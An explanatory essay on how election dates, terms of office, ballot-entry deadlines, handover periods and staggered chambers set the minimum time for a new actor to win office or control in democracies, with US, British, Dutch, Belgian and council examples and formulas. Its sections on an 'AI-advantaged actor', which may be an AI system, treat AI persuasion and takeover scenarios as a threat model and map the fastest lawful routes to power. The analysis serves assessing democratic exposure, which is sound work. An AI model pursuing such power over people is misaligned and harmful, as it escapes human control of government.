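# How election dates and terms of office limit the speed at which democratic power changes hands

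## What terms of office and election dates control

A term of office is the period for which someone is elected or appointed to a post. Terms and election dates determine when the public can replace the people who govern it. Between elections, a shift in opinion may frighten a government or push it to drop a policy, but it doesn't put anyone new in office, even if most voters now want different leaders.

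A new majority can take power within a couple of months in some countries. In others it takes several years, and longer still if the majority also needs control of every chamber that can block a law. The time depends on who chooses the leader, how long each term runs, who can cut it short, and how soon the winners take office after the vote.

### Who elects whom

Shugart and Carey (1992), in *Presidents and Assemblies*, distinguish democracies by how many agents the voters elect. In a presidential system, voters separately elect two, a president and an assembly, and each normally serves out its own term. In a parliamentary system, voters elect only the assembly, which chooses the executive and may remove it. A prime minister therefore has no guaranteed term. Bulmer (2017), in *Dissolution of Parliament*, explains that a government in such a system holds office only while a majority of members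 will support it.

Mixed systems also have an elected president, but the president and the assembly share power over the cabinet's membership, and the balance between them varies considerably. Shugart and Carey found some presidents so weak that their countries are effectively parliamentary. Ireland's voters, for example, elect a president for seven years, but the office has limited powers, so how fast an Irish government can change depends mainly on the lower house.

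The lower house is the chamber that most directly represents the population, and usually the only one that can dismiss a government. Many countries also have an upper house. Coakley (2014), in *The Strange Revival of Bicameralism*, counted 77 upper houses in March 2014 and classed only 30 as mainly directly elected. Regional councillors, heads of state or other bodies filled most of the seats in the other 47, so a swing in public opinion affects those chambers indirectly, if at all.

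### Fixed terms, maximum terms and early endings

A fixed term ends on a set date that the people in office cannot ordinarily move. The US president, for example, serves a four-year term, which The Heritage Guide to the Constitution's *Presidential Term* traces to a debate over whether the legislature or the people should decide on reappointment. A maximum term must end by a set date but may lawfully end sooner. The British Parliament has a maximum term of five years, counted from the day it first met rather than from polling day (Ridley-Castle, 2023, *Short, long, or in-between*).

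A law can be described as fixing parliamentary terms and still allow early elections. Schleiter (2018), in *Fixed Term Parliaments*, a briefing for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, gives two examples. Canada's 2007 election law was supposed to introduce fixed terms, but the governor general could still dissolve parliament when the prime minister asked. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011, since repealed, only reduced the prime minister's control over election timing. Schleiter calls a term "semi-fixed" if early elections are possible but no single politician can call one at will. Such a term is still a maximum, though it is harder to cut short.

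Presidents normally serve truly fixed terms, but parliaments that choose governments very rarely do. Of the 39 parliamentary democracies Schleiter compared, only Norway had no route to an early election. Politicians use these routes, and 42 per cent of elections in post-war Europe came before the maximum term ended.

Several devices can end a term, or a government, ahead of time:

- Dissolution ends a parliament's term so that voters must elect a new one. The result is an early election, also called a snap election, if the term still had time to run. (Prorogation, which sounds similar, only suspends sittings, and the members keep their seats.)
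- A vote of no confidence is a vote by which a parliament dismisses a government. It is "constructive" if the parliament must name a successor in the same vote.
- Recall is a vote on removing an officeholder before the term ends, usually one that citizens force by petition. Latvia applies a similar idea to a whole parliament: one-tenth of the electorate can propose a referendum on dissolving it.

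A vote of no confidence does not always produce a new leader. In 2011 three Canadian opposition parties passed one against Stephen Harper's government. Harper dissolved parliament and won a majority in the election that followed.

Staggered elections slow the transfer of power. Voters choose only one part of a chamber, called a class, at each election, so even a landslide leaves the other classes in office.

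### How long terms usually run

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, gives typical terms of office for presidents and lower houses in its *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe*. The best count for upper houses is Coakley's.

| Office | Usual term | Variation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| President (presidential and mixed systems) | 5 or 6 years | 4 in the United States; 7 for powerful presidents, mostly in autocracies | *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* |
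| Lower house | 4 or 5 years, normally a maximum in parliamentary systems | 3 to 5 across Europe | Bulmer; Schleiter |
| Upper house | 4 or 5 years in 46 of 77 chambers | 6 to 9 years in 22; variable, indefinite or other in 9 | Coakley |

Presidential terms have become longer. *Term Length and Term Limits of the Head of State* (Constitutional Design Group, 2009) covers 570 constitutions written since 1789. Among those that set a term for the head of state, the share with four-year terms fell from 45 per cent in 1900 to about 10 per cent in 2000, while the share with five-year terms rose from almost zero in the 1930s to about 45 per cent. The data include both powerful and ceremonial presidents, so they are a rough guide to how long voters wait for a new chief executive.

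The legal term of a lower house is usually longer than the actual gap between elections. Schleiter found that European parliaments lasted 3.3 years on average where a prime minister or cabinet could freely call elections, although their legal terms were four or five years. Semi-fixed parliaments lasted 3.8 years, close to their typical term of four. Countries with the longest legal terms therefore tend to vote more often. Challengers still have little control over the date, because incumbents usually choose it.

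In most countries, a parliament chosen in an early election serves a full term. In Sweden, an early election is an extra one, and the next regular election still takes place on schedule. Adding four years to the date of an early election would therefore give the wrong date for Sweden's next regular one.

Upper houses vary the most. International IDEA's *Bicameralism*, a guide for people drafting constitutions, describes longer terms, such as six years, as common for second chambers. Coakley's figures suggest that only a substantial minority have them. More importantly for the wait, 17 of the 22 chambers with terms of six years or more replaced their members in parts, typically half every three years or a third every two. Austria's Federal Council has no national election date. Its members change after each provincial election, and the provinces vote on separate cycles, six years long in Upper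 Austria and five in the other eight.

### The minimum wait

The minimum wait is the shortest lawful time from the start of an attempt to win power until the new leader holds office. It has three parts.

The largest delay is usually the time until a usable election. A vote next month is no use to a candidate who has missed the entry deadline, the last date on which a candidate or party can get on the ballot, so the assessor needs to know that date too. The deadline matters much less to someone content to back a candidate or party already standing. The same calendar can therefore mean a much longer wait for a newcomer than for someone working through people already in the race.

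The handover period runs from the vote to the day the winner takes office. Some constitutions fix that day. Paraguay's president, for example, starts a five-year term on 15 August after the election. In parliamentary systems, the length of the handover depends on whether one party wins outright. Bulmer notes that coalition talks can take weeks or months and sometimes fail, which may lead to another election.

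The last part is repeat elections, which are needed where winning one election does not give control. If voters replace a third of a chamber every two years, a party that starts with no seats and wins every contest holds only a third of the chamber after the first election. It needs a second election two years later to win a majority.

Put together:

minimum wait = time to the first usable election + time from that election to the last one needed + handover period

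In a hypothetical country with a four-year presidential term, the next election is ten months away, entry closes four months before it, and the winner takes office two months after it. A new candidate who starts today could be president in 12 months. One who starts seven months from now will have missed the entry deadline and must wait for the following election. That candidate could take office 53 months after starting, with 3 months until the missed election, 48 until the following one, and 2 until the winner takes office. Starting seven months later therefore lengthens the wait by almost three and a half years. If the late starter instead backed someone already on the ballot, that person could take office five months later.

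These figures are minimums. They are based on the attempt succeeding at the first opportunity and nobody contesting the result, and in a real campaign neither may happen.

### Holding an office and controlling a government

Winning the top office is often not enough to govern. A president whose opponents hold the assembly may be able to appoint officials and direct the executive, yet fail to pass a budget or a law. Shugart and Carey treat such disagreement as a regular source of strain in systems where the elections for president and assembly are most clearly separate.

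A government that has just won the lower house still has to bargain if the upper house can veto laws and has a different majority. International IDEA asks whether the two chambers have similar legal powers and whether the same parties control both. Australia's chambers can have different majorities because the Senate uses a different electoral system, and small parties often hold the balance of power there. Staggered Senate terms make this more likely, since some senators were elected earlier, when opinion was different.

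The Canadian and Dutch upper houses can legally veto any bill, but they seldom do. Canada's senators are appointed and provincial councillors choose the Dutch ones, so neither chamber has much standing to defy elected members. A new government in either country could probably get most of its programme through without waiting for the upper house to change, though this depends on custom, which is weaker than law when the stakes are high.

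An assessor should estimate both how long an actor must wait to win office and how long to win control of lawmaking. In a parliamentary country with a weak upper house, the two waits are nearly the same, because the majority that installs a prime minister also passes the laws. In a presidential country with a strong, staggered senate, they can be years apart. The wait for control also depends on what the actor wants to do. Blocking other people's laws may require only one chamber, while rewriting the constitution may require every chamber and a referendum.

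### Why AI raises the question

An AI-advantaged actor is a person, company, state or AI system whose access to better AI gives it an edge in persuasion and planning. Its capability lead is how long its AI stays ahead of its rivals' AI. This lead may last only months, while terms of office last years. If so, the actor could persuade voters well before the next election, and by polling day its opponents might have tools just as good.

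The election calendar limits how quickly an actor can gain power by winning votes, but the protection it gives varies. A country six weeks from a vote has much less protection than one with four years to go, and a country where party colleagues can replace the prime minister within two weeks has less than one with a fixed-term president. The calendar also matters only if the actor needs votes, which some AI takeover scenarios do not assume, and if AI can shift enough of them, which is a question for persuasion experiments.

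### The order in which to check the rules

The due date of the next election is a useful starting point for estimating when a leader could change. Early elections and removals can only make the change come sooner, while entry deadlines, handovers, staggering and postponement can only delay it.

1. Identify the office that runs the government, who fills it, and which other bodies can block it.
2. For each of these, establish whether the term is fixed or a maximum, ignoring what the law calls itself, and write down the date by which the next election must take place.
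3. Find out who can call an early election, on what grounds, and when they may not. The Venice Commission's *Report on Choosing the Date of an Election* describes constitutions that bar dissolution in the first months after an election or near the end of a president's term. Romania combines two limits: parliament must first have failed repeatedly to approve a government, and the president must have more than six months left to serve.
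4. Look for ways to remove the officeholder alone, by recall or impeachment, and for ways to change the head of government without a general election. In a parliamentary system a party can often do this by choosing a new leader, and the group that makes the choice, its selectorate, may be a few hundred members of parliament.
5. Add the entry deadline and the handover period for every route still open. The chance that a usable election falls within a given number of months is then simple arithmetic.
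6. Where a chamber is staggered, count how many elections a majority would take.
7. Check who could lawfully postpone the vote, extend the term or annul the result. Many constitutions allow a delay in wartime or under a state of emergency, and some forbid dissolution for as long as the emergency lasts.

The shortest route remaining at the end gives the minimum wait for the office. The wait for control is often longer. Someone who stops at the second step will miss both the party-room vote that could replace a prime minister next week and the senators who will not face voters for another five years.

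## Counting the wait under a fixed term

Under a fixed term, the date of the next election is public years ahead, so the minimum wait is easy to calculate once the start date is known. The start date is usually uncertain, because an assessor can rarely tell whether an AI-advantaged actor would gain its edge in persuasion next month or two years from now. The calculation below therefore treats the start as equally likely to fall at any point between two elections.

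### The formula

It needs three lengths of time, all in months:

- T is the term, which is also the gap between one polling day and the next.
- d is how long before polling day a newcomer must start in order to get on the ballot. It covers the entry deadline and any time spent collecting signatures before it.
- h is the handover period.

Suppose polling day is u months away when the attempt starts. If u is at least d, the wait is u + h. If u is less than d, the newcomer has missed the deadline, and the wait is u + T + h.

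Someone who starts exactly d months before polling day has the shortest wait, d + h. Someone who starts a day later has almost the longest, d + h + T. Every wait between those two is equally likely if every starting point is, which gives:

average wait = d + T/2 + h

chance of holding office within L months = (L − d − h) / T

The chance is zero if L is shorter than d + h and reaches 100 per cent when L equals d + h + T. Like the minimum wait, this calculation assumes success at the first opportunity, so the real chance of taking office is lower.

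For example, a four-year presidential term with a three-month lead time for newcomers and a handover of two and a half months gives T = 48, d = 3 and h = 2.5. The wait ranges from 5.5 to 53.5 months and averages 3 + 24 + 2.5 = 29.5 months. The chance of holding office within six months is (6 − 5.5) / 48, or about 1 per cent, because the newcomer would have to start in one particular fortnight of the four years.

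If people back a candidate who is already on the ballot, d is near zero. The average wait falls only to 26.5 months, but the chance of waiting six months or less rises to 3.5 / 48, or about 7 per cent.

| Months allowed (L) | Newcomer (d = 3) | Backer of a candidate already standing (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1% |
| 6 | 1% | 7% |
| 12 | 14% | 20% |
| 24 | 39% | 45% |
| 36 | 64% | 70% |
| 48 | 89% | 95% |

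From six months onwards, the gap between the columns is always d/T, here about six percentage points. This makes a sevenfold difference to an actor in a hurry but hardly matters to one who has three years. Entry deadlines therefore mainly hinder fast attempts.

Even the 7 per cent is somewhat high, because it includes cases where people start backing a candidate the day before the vote. Changing enough minds takes time, and that time enters the formula the same way d does. If it takes a month, the six-month chance drops to about 5 per cent.

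The formula also requires a fixed term. Where elections can come early, halving the average gap between them underestimates the average wait. Suppose half the gaps last 24 months and half last 48. The average gap is 36 months, and half of that is 18. But a randomly chosen day is twice as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one, so the average wait until the next election is 20 months.

### The United States from 6 December 2026

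The averages are unnecessary when both the start date and the election date are known. Article II of the US Constitution sets the president's term at four years, according to Annenberg Classroom's civics guide *20th amendment*. The federal government's *Overview of the presidential election process* gives polling day as the first Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so the next presidential election is on 7 November 2028. The winner takes office on 20 January 2029. For an attempt that starts on 6 December 2026, polling day is 702 days away and the inauguration is 776 days away, or about 25 and a half months.

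The chance of becoming president through an election within six months is therefore zero until 20 July 2028. During the 110 days from then to polling day, someone backing a candidate already in the race could see that candidate take office within six months. Those 110 days are 7.5 per cent of the four-year cycle, close to the figure in the worked example.

At least two months of the American wait come after the vote. Voters formally choose electors, who then choose the president. The electors meet on the first Tuesday after the second Wednesday in December, which is 19 December in 2028, according to the Hawaii Office of Elections' *Electoral College*. Their votes must reach federal and state officials by the fourth Wednesday of that month, and the archivist of the United States passes the certificates to the new Congress by about 3 January, according to the schedule for the previous election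 in the National Archives' *Electoral College*. Congress counts the votes a few days later. Finishing these steps early would not bring the inauguration forward, because the Constitution sets the hour at which the old term ends.

The handover used to be six weeks longer. Presidents originally took office on 4 March, which gave new members of Congress time to settle their affairs at home and travel to Washington. Annenberg Classroom explains that as transport and communications improved, the delay kept departing presidents and Congresses in office longer than necessary. The Twentieth Amendment moved the inauguration to 20 January and the start of a new Congress to 3 January.

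The states ratified the Twentieth Amendment on 23 January 1933, but the new dates took effect only on 15 October, according to *Twentieth Amendment* (2022), part of the US Government Publishing Office's annotated constitution. Franklin Roosevelt's first inauguration was therefore the last on the old schedule, which had held since John Adams, according to DocsTeach's *Twentieth Amendment*. Roosevelt took office 116 days after winning the election.

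Under the old rule, the winner in 2028 would wait 117 days instead of 74. In the worked example, the longer wait lowers a backer's six-month chance from 7 per cent to 4.5 per cent and a newcomer's to zero. A longer handover slows a hostile winner, but it also leaves a defeated government in office longer, which the reformers of the 1930s wanted to stop.

### Getting on the American ballot

There is no national deadline for entering a US presidential race. Each state sets its own rules, as Ballotpedia's *Filing deadlines for independent presidential candidates, 2024* explains, so d depends on the state and on the kind of candidate. Texas, which has 40 of the 538 electors, shows how wide the range is within a single state. Texas Secretary of State's *Running for President in Texas (in 2028)* lists four routes:

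- Republicans and Democrats who want to enter their party's primary must file by 14 December 2027 at the latest, almost 11 months before polling day. The parties may set an earlier date.
- Independents must file a petition by 8 May 2028 with 113,887 signatures from registered voters who did not vote in either party's presidential primary. They can't start collecting until after the primary on 7 March, which leaves 62 days and means more than 1,800 valid signatures a day.
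- Smaller parties that already have a place on the ballot choose nominees under their own rules.
- Write-in candidates, whose names voters add by hand, must still declare themselves between 22 July and 21 August and supply written consent from 40 prospective electors.

Minnesota is much easier for independents, who need 2,000 signatures by 22 August 2028, 77 days before the vote, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Filing for U.S. President and Vice President*. The 2024 deadlines were just as uneven. The Federal Election Commission's *2024 Presidential Primary Dates and Candidate Filing Deadlines for Ballot Access* lists deadlines for independents of 27 May in Montana and 6 September in Kentucky and Mississippi. Maine's primary closed to new entrants on 1 December 2023, more than 11 months before the general election.

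| Date | Step | Days from 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2027 | Latest closing date for the Texas primaries | 373 |
| 7 March 2028 | Super Tuesday, including the Texas primaries | 457 |
| 8 May 2028 | Texas closes to independents | 519 |
| 21 August 2028 | Texas closes to write-in candidates | 624 |
| 22 August 2028 | Minnesota closes to independents | 625 |
| 7 November 2028 | Polling day | 702 |
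| 19 December 2028 | Electors vote | 744 |
| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration | 776 |

An independent who misses one state's deadline can still win the necessary 270 electors elsewhere. Missing Texas, for example, would leave 498 electors to compete for, and each further missed deadline would shrink that pool. In practice, d for an independent depends on which states the candidate hopes to win, and it is longer than the most lenient state's deadline suggests.

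The three months in the worked example are fewer than a newcomer would need in the United States. With the Texas primary deadline as d, the shortest possible wait for the presidency is 403 days, or just over 13 months, and the average is about 37 months. Even an independent who filed in Texas on the last day would be 257 days from the inauguration, so neither a party candidate nor an independent could take office within six months of starting.

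The primaries also come early. In June 2026, Rhode Island moved its presidential primary to the first Tuesday in March, known as Super Tuesday, joining 13 other states, according to FrontloadingHQ's *Gov. McKee's signature moves Rhode Island presidential primary to Super Tuesday* (2026). A large share of the delegates who choose the nominees will thus be settled eight months before the general election. More states may still move their primaries, so an assessor should check these dates again in late 2027. The parties also have rules about which states may vote first. When New Hampshire Democrats voted too early in 2024, the national party at first said the state would forfeit its delegates, according to Ballotpedia's *Changes to the 2028 Democratic presidential primary calendar*.

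Someone who skipped the primaries could still become a major party's nominee if its convention agreed. Texas lets a party certify its nominee as late as 71 days before polling day, or on the first business day after its convention ends if that is later. In 2024 Joe Biden withdrew in July and the Democrats nominated Kamala Harris in early August, although she had not run in that year's presidential primaries. But she was the sitting vice-president, and the delegates had been chosen to support Biden. A party seems unlikely to do the same for an outsider, though no law imposes the 11-month lead time on a candidate whom the delegates want.

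Deadlines can also be much shorter than any of these. Nominations for Britain's 2024 general election closed on 7 June, 27 days before the vote.

### Handover periods in other countries

Britain has one of the fastest handovers. Voters elected a new Parliament on 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer became prime minister the next day. The handover takes a little longer when no party wins a majority, as in 2010, when David Cameron took office five days after the vote.

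In countries where coalition governments are the norm, h depends on negotiations, so nobody can look it up beforehand. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* examines 17 West European democracies from 1945 to 2019. Forming a government took about three months on average in Belgium and the Netherlands and about two in Austria, but normally less than a week in Britain, France and Greece. The regional average rose from about one month between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s to about two between the late 1990s and the late 2010s.

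Recent handovers in both of the slow countries took much longer than the old averages. The Dutch voted on 29 October 2025 and had a new government on 23 February 2026. That was 117 days according to the Associated Press (2026), as long as the American handover would be if presidents still took office in March. Three parties reached a coalition agreement only at the end of January, and they held just 66 of the 150 seats, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *House and new cabinet debate government's statement of policy* (2026). Belgium voted on 9 June 2024, and Bart De Wever's government took office on 3 February 2025, almost eight months later according to Belga News Agency's *De Wever and ministers sworn in at Palace*. This was quick for Belgium, which had waited 493 days after its 2019 election and a record 541 after the one in 2010 (Eunews, 2025).

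The last column of this table shows how much these differences matter by putting each handover into the formula for someone backing a candidate already on the ballot, as if every country had a fixed 48-month term. Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium don't have one, so the column shows only the effect of h, not their actual exposure.

| Country | Polling day | New leader takes office | Days | Six-month chance with T = 48, d = 0 |
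|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4 July 2024 | 5 July 2024 | 1 | 12% |
| United States | 5 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 76 | 7% |
| Netherlands | 29 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 | 117 | 4.5% |
| Belgium | 9 June 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 239 | 0% |

A slow handover is not a reliable safeguard. Fewer than 5 per cent of West European governments since 1945 took more than three months to form. Coalition talks are also unnecessary if one party wins an outright majority, which an actor with a large advantage in persuasion might bring about. An assessor should use the country's fastest plausible handover to estimate the minimum wait, and the average to estimate the likely wait.

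Coalition talks could take longer than usual if a new party wins without a majority, because it has never governed with any of the other parties. *Pre-electoral coalitions, familiarity, and delays in government formation* attributes part of the 134-day Swedish impasse of 2018–19 to a lack of trust between parties that had not governed together before. The evidence is thin. It comes mainly from 37 interviews about that one case, because such effects are hard to detect in the paper's statistics for 17 countries.

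Figures for h from different studies are often not comparable. *The Duration of Caretaker Periods and the Formation of Parliamentary Governments* (Bromo, 2026) covers more than 900 caretaker periods in 34 parliamentary democracies between 1945 and 2020. A caretaker period is when the outgoing government stays on without a parliament that can support or dismiss it. Periods that included an election lasted 91 days on average. But the count starts when the prime minister resigns, parliament dissolves or voters go to the polls, whichever comes first, so the 91 days often include the campaign. Adding them to the time until polling day would then count the campaign twice. Belgium's record wait is 541 days from the election but 593 on Bromo's count.

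Repeat elections after failed talks can add months. Bulgaria voted in April, July and November 2021 before a government won parliament's approval in December. Bromo counts 254 days from the start of the crisis to that approval. In the meantime, the outgoing cabinet or an interim one runs the country. By convention it handles only routine business, but few constitutions specify what it may not do.

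### When the actor can choose the country

The figures so far are for one country. An actor that would accept power in any of several democracies faces a much shorter wait, because some country is nearly always about to vote.

Between 6 June and 5 December 2026, at least 16 countries with competitive elections had scheduled a national vote that could change who ran the government. Armenia and Kosovo voted in June, when Peru and Colombia also held presidential run-offs. Zambia followed in August, Sweden and São Tomé and Príncipe in September, and Latvia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil, Serbia and Israel in October. Grenada, New Zealand and Spain had elections in November, and Gambia on 5 December. A stricter definition of democracy might exclude Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Gambia, Kosovo, Serbia and Zambia, leaving ten.

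The count leaves out the US congressional elections of 3 November, which did not decide the presidency, and presidential elections in Bulgaria and Cape Verde, where a prime minister leads the government. It also leaves out Russia, Algeria and Kazakhstan, which held elections but are not democracies. The total is close to what we would expect if 100 democracies each voted every four years, since 12 or 13 of them would then vote in an average six months.

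At most eight of the 16 gave a newcomer a usable opening. Someone who started on 6 June and needed three months to get on a ballot would have missed the first five. Three of the remaining 11 voted too late for a change of leader by 5 December. Brazil's next president takes office on 5 January 2027, Spain voted six days before the window closed, and Gambia voted on the last day. Serbia, one of the remaining eight, set the date of its early election less than seven weeks ahead, so nobody could have planned for it in June. Someone backing existing candidates could also have used the first five, for a total of up to 13.

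The formula extends to several countries if their election dates are unrelated. Where p is the chance for one country, the chance that at least one of N countries offers an opening is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

At the worked example's 7 per cent per country, a backer has a 78 per cent chance of at least one opening within six months across 20 countries. A newcomer has a 19 per cent chance across 20 countries and a 65 per cent chance across 100. For real countries, an assessor can read the dates instead of calculating probabilities. On 6 December 2026, for example, Dominica's election is ten days away and Nigeria's is due on 16 January 2027, though Nigeria's next president does not take office until 29 May.

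How much this matters depends on what the actor wants. Any friendly government might suit an actor that wants a legal base or a vote in an international body. An actor that wants authority over the leading AI companies, or over a large army, has only a few countries to choose from, and winning power in Grenada does not shorten the 776-day wait in the United States. An assessor should list the countries that would serve the actor's purpose before counting elections, since the count for the whole world will nearly always look alarming.

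### Common errors

Most wrong estimates come from a handful of slips.

- Counting only to polling day. This takes 74 days off the American wait in 2028–29, and it would have taken 239 off the Belgian one in 2024–25.
- Dividing the months allowed by the term. Six months out of 48 looks like a 12.5 per cent chance, but that is right only if entry and handover take no time at all. With the worked example's figures the true chance for a newcomer is about 1 per cent.
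- Treating the average as a minimum. An average wait of 29.5 months does not make a country safe for the next two years. In the same example, 39 per cent of starting dates put a newcomer in office within 24 months.
- Using the average when the dates are known. The average for a four-year term says nothing about a country that votes in six weeks. The opposite slip is to keep quoting a figure after its date has passed: the 776 days shrink to 411 for an attempt that starts a year later.
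- Adding the handover twice. Someone who misses the 2028 election can take office on 20 January 2033, four years after the previous inauguration. The handover already falls inside those four years, and adding another 74 days gives a date in April that has no legal meaning.
- Taking the filing date as the start date. A candidate who needs two months to collect signatures must begin two months before the deadline, so d is longer than the gap between the deadline and the vote.

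## How many elections it takes to win a staggered chamber

Unlike a presidential election, which fills the whole office at once, each election to a staggered chamber fills only one class of seats. How long a party waits for a majority therefore depends on the number of classes, the time between elections and the share of contests it wins.

### The rule

Suppose a chamber has k equal classes and a new party starts with no seats. Each election fills 1/k of the chamber. If the party wins a share p of the seats contested each time, then after m elections it holds:

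share of the chamber = mp/k

This works as long as m is no greater than k. After k elections every class has voted once, and from then on the party is defending seats it already holds. A majority is more than half the chamber, so mp/k must be greater than 1/2, which gives:

m > k/(2p)

A chamber's seats are divided into k equal classes, and one class is elected at a time. If a party starts with no seats and wins a share p of the contests at each election, the number of elections it needs for a majority is the first whole number above k/(2p). With three classes, a party that wins every contest needs two elections, because k/(2p) is 1.5. If it wins only 60 per cent of the contests, k/(2p) is 2.5 and it needs three. A party that wins half the contests or fewer at each election never gets a majority.

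The extra delay is (m − 1) times the gap between elections. This table applies the rule to six-year terms and the two patterns that Coakley found most often in upper houses with long terms.

| Share of contested seats won | Half the chamber every three years | A third every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 elections, 3 years from first to last | 2 elections, 2 years |
| 80% | 2 elections, 3 years | 2 elections, 2 years |
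| 75% | 2 elections, 3 years | 3 elections, 4 years |
| 60% | 2 elections, 3 years | 3 elections, 4 years |

A party that starts with no seats always needs two elections to win a majority in a chamber that elects half its members at a time, because winning every seat at the first election gives it exactly half. In the Philippines, for example, 12 of the 24 Senate seats are up for election on 8 May 2028, and a majority is 13. A new party that won all 12 would be one seat short until 2031. If terms are the same length, a party can win a chamber that elects a third of its members at a time sooner than one that elects half, but only if it wins more than 75 per cent of the seats contested. With a smaller majority of those seats, it takes longer.

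The voting system can limit p, the share of contested seats a party wins. Each Argentine province has three senators, with two seats going to the leading party and one to the runner-up, according to J-PAL's research summary *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*. A party that came first everywhere would therefore win only two-thirds of the seats. With three classes, k/(2p) is 2.25, so the party would need all three elections to win a majority.

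An established party usually needs fewer elections than a new one. If it already holds a share s of every class, with s below one half and p above it, the rule becomes:

m > k(1/2 − s)/(p − s)

A party that holds 45 per cent of the seats in each of three classes gains a majority after one election if it wins 65 per cent of the seats contested. Similarly, in the United States in November 2026, the Democrats and two allied independents went from 47 to 56 of the 100 Senate seats by winning 22 of the 35 contests. A new party that won the same 22 contests would have held only 22 seats. Like entry deadlines, staggering delays newcomers far more than those who work through people already in the system.

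### The United States Senate

US senators serve six-year terms and are divided into three classes, one of which is up for election every two years. The first Senate drew lots in May 1789 to divide its members into these classes. Each state's two senators belong to different classes, so a state normally fills only one seat at a time.

Classes 1 and 2 have 33 seats each, and Class 3 has 34. This table shows how many seats a new party would hold if it won every regular contest, and if it won 60 per cent of them.

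| Election | Class | Seats up | Total after a clean sweep | Total at 60% | New members take office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | 3 | 34 | 34 | about 20 | January 2029 |
| November 2030 | 1 | 33 | 67 | about 40 | January 2031 |
| November 2032 | 2 | 33 | 100 | 60 | January 2033 |

A Senate majority is 51 seats, so even after a clean sweep the new party would not have one until 3 January 2031. That is 1,489 days after 6 December 2026, nearly twice the 776-day wait for the presidency. All 435 seats in the House of Representatives are up for election every two years, so the party could win the House and the White House in 2028 and govern for about two years without a Senate majority.

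To get that majority by 2031, it would have to win 51 of the 67 contests, or 76 per cent. Fifty would be enough if it also held the vice-presidency, because the vice-president breaks ties. If it won 60 per cent of contests, it would not get the majority until January 2033.

A new party with only 34 Senate seats could still block treaties, constitutional amendments and the conviction of an impeached president, because each needs two-thirds of the senators voting. Staggered elections may therefore barely delay the party's power to block these measures, even though they delay its power to pass laws by years.

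Special elections, which fill seats vacated mid-term, change these totals only slightly. Minnesota will hold one in November 2027 because Senator Amy Klobuchar has been elected governor, according to MPR News' *With Klobuchar heading to the governor's office* (2026). Tennessee will hold another in November 2028 for Marsha Blackburn's seat. The U.S. Senate's official list, *Class I*, includes both seats among those with terms running until January 2031. A new party that won both special elections and every regular contest would have 36 seats in January 2029 instead of 34.

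It would still have 67 seats in 2031. According to the U.S. Senate, senators who win a special election serve only the rest of the term, so both seats will be up again in 2030. Only a special election for a Class 2 seat could raise the 2031 total above 67.

Seats can also change hands without an election, when a governor appoints a replacement or a senator switches parties. Minnesota's governor, for example, will appoint a temporary senator to serve until the special election, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). But a new party with 36 seats would be 15 short of a majority in January 2029, and would need an extraordinary number of vacancies or defections to close the gap.

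### English councils in May 2026

Some English councils elect about a third of their members at a time, so a big win can give a party little control. This happened on 7 May 2026 in Hyndburn and Burnley, two Lancashire councils where Reform UK, a right-wing party, had won no seats at the previous elections in 2024.

| | Hyndburn | Burnley |
|---|---|---|
| Seats contested | 11 of 35 | 15 of 45 |
| Reform's share of the vote | 42% | 43% |
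| Contests Reform won | 8 (73%) | 11 (73%) |
| Reform's seats afterwards | 8 of 35 (23%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Who ran the council afterwards | Labour, now without a majority | The same coalition of independents, Liberal Democrats and Greens |

The vote weakened the incumbents and left Labour with 17 seats in Hyndburn, one short of a majority, but it did not put the winner in charge of either council. Both reappointed their leaders later that month.

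London's boroughs and Birmingham elected every councillor on the same day, so a party that won 73 per cent of the contests in any of those councils would have had a majority immediately. Winning at the same rate across all of Hyndburn would have given Reform about 25 of the 35 seats. This is only a rough estimate, because five of Hyndburn's 16 wards had no seat up for election and might have voted differently.

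On 3 November 2026, all 120 seats in Florida's House were up for election, and the Democrats gained 16, or 13 per cent of the chamber. In the state Senate, where 20 of the 40 seats were up, they gained one, or 2.5 per cent. Electing half the seats should roughly halve a party's gain, so staggering explains only part of the difference. Which districts were up presumably mattered as well.

At Hyndburn's rate, p is 8/11 and k/(2p) is 2.06, so Reform would need three elections to win a majority there. It would have about 17 seats after two elections, one short of the 18 it needs, and about 25 after three. A new party that won US Senate contests at the same rate would have about 49 seats in January 2031, also just short of a majority.

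Burnley's figures are almost identical. At the same rate, Reform would have 22 seats after two elections, one short of the 23 it needs. But one of its 12 current seats belongs to a councillor who was elected as a Conservative and wasn't up for election in May. If that seat is not up at the second election either, Reform could reach 23 after two. When a result is this close to a majority, the rule gives a good estimate, but the assessor still has to count the actual seats.

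The delay may also be shorter than one would expect from the number of elections. These councils normally hold elections in three years out of every four, so three elections starting in 2026 would be over by May 2028. The later ones may not take place, because the government plans to replace several Lancashire boroughs with larger councils. The first election to a new council normally fills every seat at once, so staggering would not slow a change of control at that election.

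Reform would also have to keep winning. In May it took a seat in Huncoat, a Hyndburn ward, with 49 per cent of the vote. At a by-election there on 12 November it got only 30 per cent, and Labour held the seat. Restore Britain, which had not stood in the ward in May, won 28 per cent. One by-election with a turnout of 26 per cent is weak evidence of a wider decline, but new rivals have time to appear when a party needs three elections to win control.

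### Madison's case for a slow Senate, and the objection

The classic argument for a slow-changing upper house is in Federalist 62 and 63, two essays from 1788 that scholars usually attribute to James Madison. They were part of a campaign to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution.

In Federalist 62, Madison argues that large assemblies are prone to sudden passions and can be swayed by factious leaders. A second chamber makes abuse of power harder, since anyone attempting it would need two bodies to agree. He also worries about laws changing every time new members arrive. Farmers and merchants can't plan around such laws, he writes, while a wealthy and well-informed few profit from each change.

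Federalist 63 is more relevant to the concern about AI persuasion. Madison describes times when the public, "misled by the artful misrepresentations of interested men", calls for measures it will later regret. A steadier chamber can resist those measures until people have had time to reconsider. He suggests that such a chamber might have spared Athens the shame of condemning citizens to drink hemlock one day and building statues of them the next.

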